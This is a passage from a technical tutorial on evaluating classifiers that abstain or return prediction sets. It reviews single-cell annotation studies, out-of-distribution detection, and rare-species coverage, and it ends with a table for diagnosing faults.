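Classifier 2 is better once unknown inputs exceed about 11%. Many benchmarks contain as many unknown inputs as known ones, so classifier 2 would score higher on them, even though classifier 1 is better for a clinic where one patient in fifty has an unlisted disease. Since the builder rarely knows π, results should cover its whole plausible range. This takes little work, because each classifier's score is a straight line in π. Similar new classes and plainly different inputs are worth plotting as separate lines, because the share given ∅ can differ greatly between them.

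CeLLTra instead takes the harmonic mean of its scores on seen and unseen cell types. This gives the two scores equal weight, no matter how rare new types are in practice.

Giving ∅ a score of 0 on known inputs is also a choice, equivalent to setting δ = 1, where a refusal is as bad as a wrong answer. With δ = 0.5, each refused known input scores 0.5, and the scores at π = 0 become 0.833 for classifier 1 and 0.840 for classifier 2. Classifier 2 then scores higher at every share of unknown inputs, as it does for any δ below 0.575. The test should therefore use the same δ as the decision rule.

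### Naming cell types

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures which genes are active in individual cells. Classifiers trained on labelled reference cells predict the type of each new cell. Cell types form a hierarchy, and new samples often contain types missing from the reference, so the task suits both set-valued prediction and abstention.

In *Uncertainty-aware single-cell annotation with a hierarchical reject option*, Theunissen, Mortier and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of rejection on five datasets, including human blood cells and fly tissue. With full rejection, the classifier gives no label if the top class probability is below a threshold. With partial rejection, it moves up the hierarchy until it reaches a group of cell types whose total probability is high enough. If no single type of T cell is probable enough, for example, it can return "T cell", meaning the set of all T-cell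 types. It leaves the cell unlabelled only if it reaches the root, which contains every known type.

The tests covered logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest, each in a flat version and in a hierarchical one that makes a separate decision at every branch. Partial rejection left far fewer cells unlabelled than full rejection at the same threshold. The hierarchical versions tended to reject fewer cells than the flat ones, except for the support vector machine on the two fly datasets.

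The horizontal axis of their accuracy curves shows the threshold, not the share of cells refused. Logistic regression's curve was nearly flat until it rose sharply near the end, but the classifier refused few cells until the threshold was high, so the flat stretch doesn't show that its refusals were useless. Theunissen and colleagues argue that its accuracy of 80% to 90% is evidence against overconfidence, but a classifier that makes predictions with 99% confidence and is right 85% of the time is overconfident. They also counted a broad label as correct if it contained the true type, so accuracy can rise just because labels become vaguer. A utility that decreases with set size would correct for this.

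They did not test unseen cell types, because their confidence scores measure aleatoric uncertainty. The same group took up that question in a second study. Theunissen, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of out-of-distribution detection methods for data shifts in single-cell transcriptomics*, tested six methods on three datasets, with the following results for new cell types:

| Training cells | Test cells | New types | Best method | AUROC |
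|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | Bone marrow | 6 | Energy | 91.5% |
| Lung transplants | Lung biopsy | 3 | Ensemble | 96% |
| Healthy controls | Patients with pulmonary fibrosis | 19 | Ensemble | 75.6% |
| Healthy controls | Patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 8 | Energy | 70.5% |
| Healthy controls, rarest types removed | Healthy controls | 22, 34 or 42 | Nearest neighbours | 82.8%, 86.5%, 80.1% |

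The energy score is based on the sum of the exponentiated logits, which the softmax divides out. It needs no retraining, and Theunissen and colleagues recommend it because it did best overall. Nearest-neighbour distance came first only in the artificial test in the last row, so they conclude that such tests don't represent real use. However, that test was extreme because it removed between a third and two thirds of the 60 types at once. Leaving out one type at a time may be more realistic, but the builder should also include new data from a real source where possible.

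The posterior network, the method closest to a density gate, did worst. It uses a normalising flow to learn a separate density for each class while also learning the features. It was less accurate on known cells than the other methods, its results varied from run to run, and it learned nothing on the largest dataset under any setting. The researchers suspect that density estimation was the problem but leave the question open.

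The study also shows why shifted inputs need their own test. Switching to another sequencing protocol changed the overall distribution more than switching to another tissue did, yet it reduced the accuracy of the cell labels less, probably because classifiers rely on a limited set of marker genes, which a new protocol may leave intact. In the lung data, the energy score separated the cells from the new protocol perfectly (AUROC 100%). A gate based on that score could refuse all of them, including many that the classifier would have labelled correctly. In the blood data, no method reliably recognised the cells from the new protocol.

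The AUROC values don't show how a particular threshold would perform, and the researchers leave users to choose one. All six methods also returned a single type rather than a set. *Conformal inference for reliable single cell RNA-seq annotation* (López-De-Castro, García-Galindo and colleagues, 2025) tested a gate and prediction sets together in ten experiments. The gate is a network that compresses and reconstructs each cell's gene activity. It refuses cells whose reconstruction error is high compared with the errors for held-out known cells, and the other cells get a conformal prediction set.

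In one test, López-De-Castro and colleagues left naive B cells, a type of immune cell, out of the reference data. The gate rejected most of them, even with strict limits on how many known cells it could reject. The rejection rate for known cells stayed within those limits on healthy lung tissue but exceeded them on tissue from cancer patients, where the known cells had also changed.

Even a good gate can produce mostly false alarms when cells of new types are rare. Naive B cells made up 1.54% of the healthy sample. If a gate returns ∅ for 90% of them and for 5% of known cells, then 10,000 cells produce about 139 correct empty sets and 492 false ones. Nearly four in five empty sets would belong to known types. A biologist looking for new cell types needs this figure, which neither AUROC nor the share of unknown cells given ∅ provides.

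New cells that the gate misses also lower coverage. In the pancreas experiments, which left out six cell types, coverage was well below its target when the gate refused few cells and rose toward the target as the gate became stricter. In one of the four experiments, coverage stayed low even after the gate had caught most of the new cells. López-De-Castro and colleagues think some known cells had shifted as well.

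### Rare plants and insects

Kasa, Lowe and Taylor (2026), in *Using Set Learning to Improve Set-Valued Classifiers on Long-tailed Data*, show how much average coverage can hide even without new classes. They trained four networks on each of two collections, plant photographs covering 1,081 species and a much larger insect collection. Some plant species had as few as four images. They set a threshold on the class probabilities for 90% coverage over all inputs, then measured coverage for each species and averaged the results, so that every species counted equally:

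| Training loss | Plants: coverage | Plants: set size | Insects: coverage | Insects: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.1% | 3.1 | 77.9% | 1.7 |
| Odd-one-out, equal computation | 59.0% | 2.3 | 76.6% | 31.2 |
| Odd-one-out, new version | 67.0% | 3.4 | 80.5% | 1.6 |

With the standard loss, the sets missed the true species 44% of the time, averaged across plant species. The odd-one-out loss adds up the logits of three examples, two from one class and one from another, and trains the network to name the class that appears twice. Kasa and colleagues developed a version that takes less computation and forms these groups from examples already in the training batch. Their version raised coverage for plants by 11 percentage points, with slightly larger sets.

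The middle row shows why coverage and set size should be considered together. On insects, the earlier odd-one-out loss had nearly the same coverage as the standard loss, but its sets were 18 times as large. The tests contained only known species, so they don't show whether better coverage of rare species makes it harder to recognise a new species.

### Tracing faults to their source

Test results often point to the step that needs work:

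| Symptom | Likely cause | Step to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ on ambiguous inputs where data are plentiful | The threshold applies to class probabilities, or abstaining is worth more than a large set | The decision rule, the utility and δ |
| A confident set for members of a similar new class | The features or the density score can't tell the new class from an old one | The network's features, then the density score |
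| A rising refusal rate after deployment | Changed conditions, a new class, or a different mix of known classes | Fresh labelled data, then the thresholds or retraining |
| More held-out known inputs refused than planned | The builder set the threshold on training examples | The threshold |
| ∅ mostly on one rare class | One density threshold for all classes | Class thresholds |
| The planned acceptance rate but low coverage | Poor class probabilities | Probability estimates and calibration |
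| A flat accuracy-rejection curve on the mixture | The score measures neither ambiguity nor lack of data | The density score |

To check for the first fault, the builder can compare the densities of refused and accepted inputs. If they are similar, the empty sets don't come from a lack of nearby training data. López-De-Castro and colleagues interpret the occasional empty set from their conformal step as a sign of extreme uncertainty or a changed distribution. But that step applies a threshold to class probabilities, so an ordinary tie between classes can also produce an empty set.

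Confident sets for new classes that resemble known ones are harder to fix. *Hierarchical progressive learning of cell identities in single-cell data* attributes this problem to refusal rules that use only the class probabilities, and adds a separate model of what known cells look like. If the classifier already has a density gate, the builder can train a second, simple classifier on the network's features to separate the left-out class from the known classes. If the second classifier succeeds, the features contain the difference, and a better density score may detect it. If it fails, no score computed from those features is likely to help.

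When the refusal rate rises, the first step is to rule out chance. A gate designed to refuse 2% of known inputs should refuse about 10 in a batch of 500, and 20 or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. To look for the cause, López-De-Castro and colleagues rank each new input's score among those of the held-out known inputs. If nothing has changed, the ranks are spread evenly. A peak at the unfamiliar end with an even spread elsewhere suggests a small group of new cells or a slight shift in the data. In their cancer samples, the whole distribution was clearly distorted.

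The gate may miss a shift that leaves density scores unchanged, so a second check is worthwhile. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated changes in image quality, patient sex, ethnicity and other illnesses in a collection of retinal photographs. The most reliable of three tests was a classifier trained to tell original images from recent ones, which it can do only if the two groups differ. Experts should then label a sample of the refused inputs. If most belong to known classes, recalibrating the thresholds may be enough, but if many belong to a new class, the builder needs to add that class and retrain.
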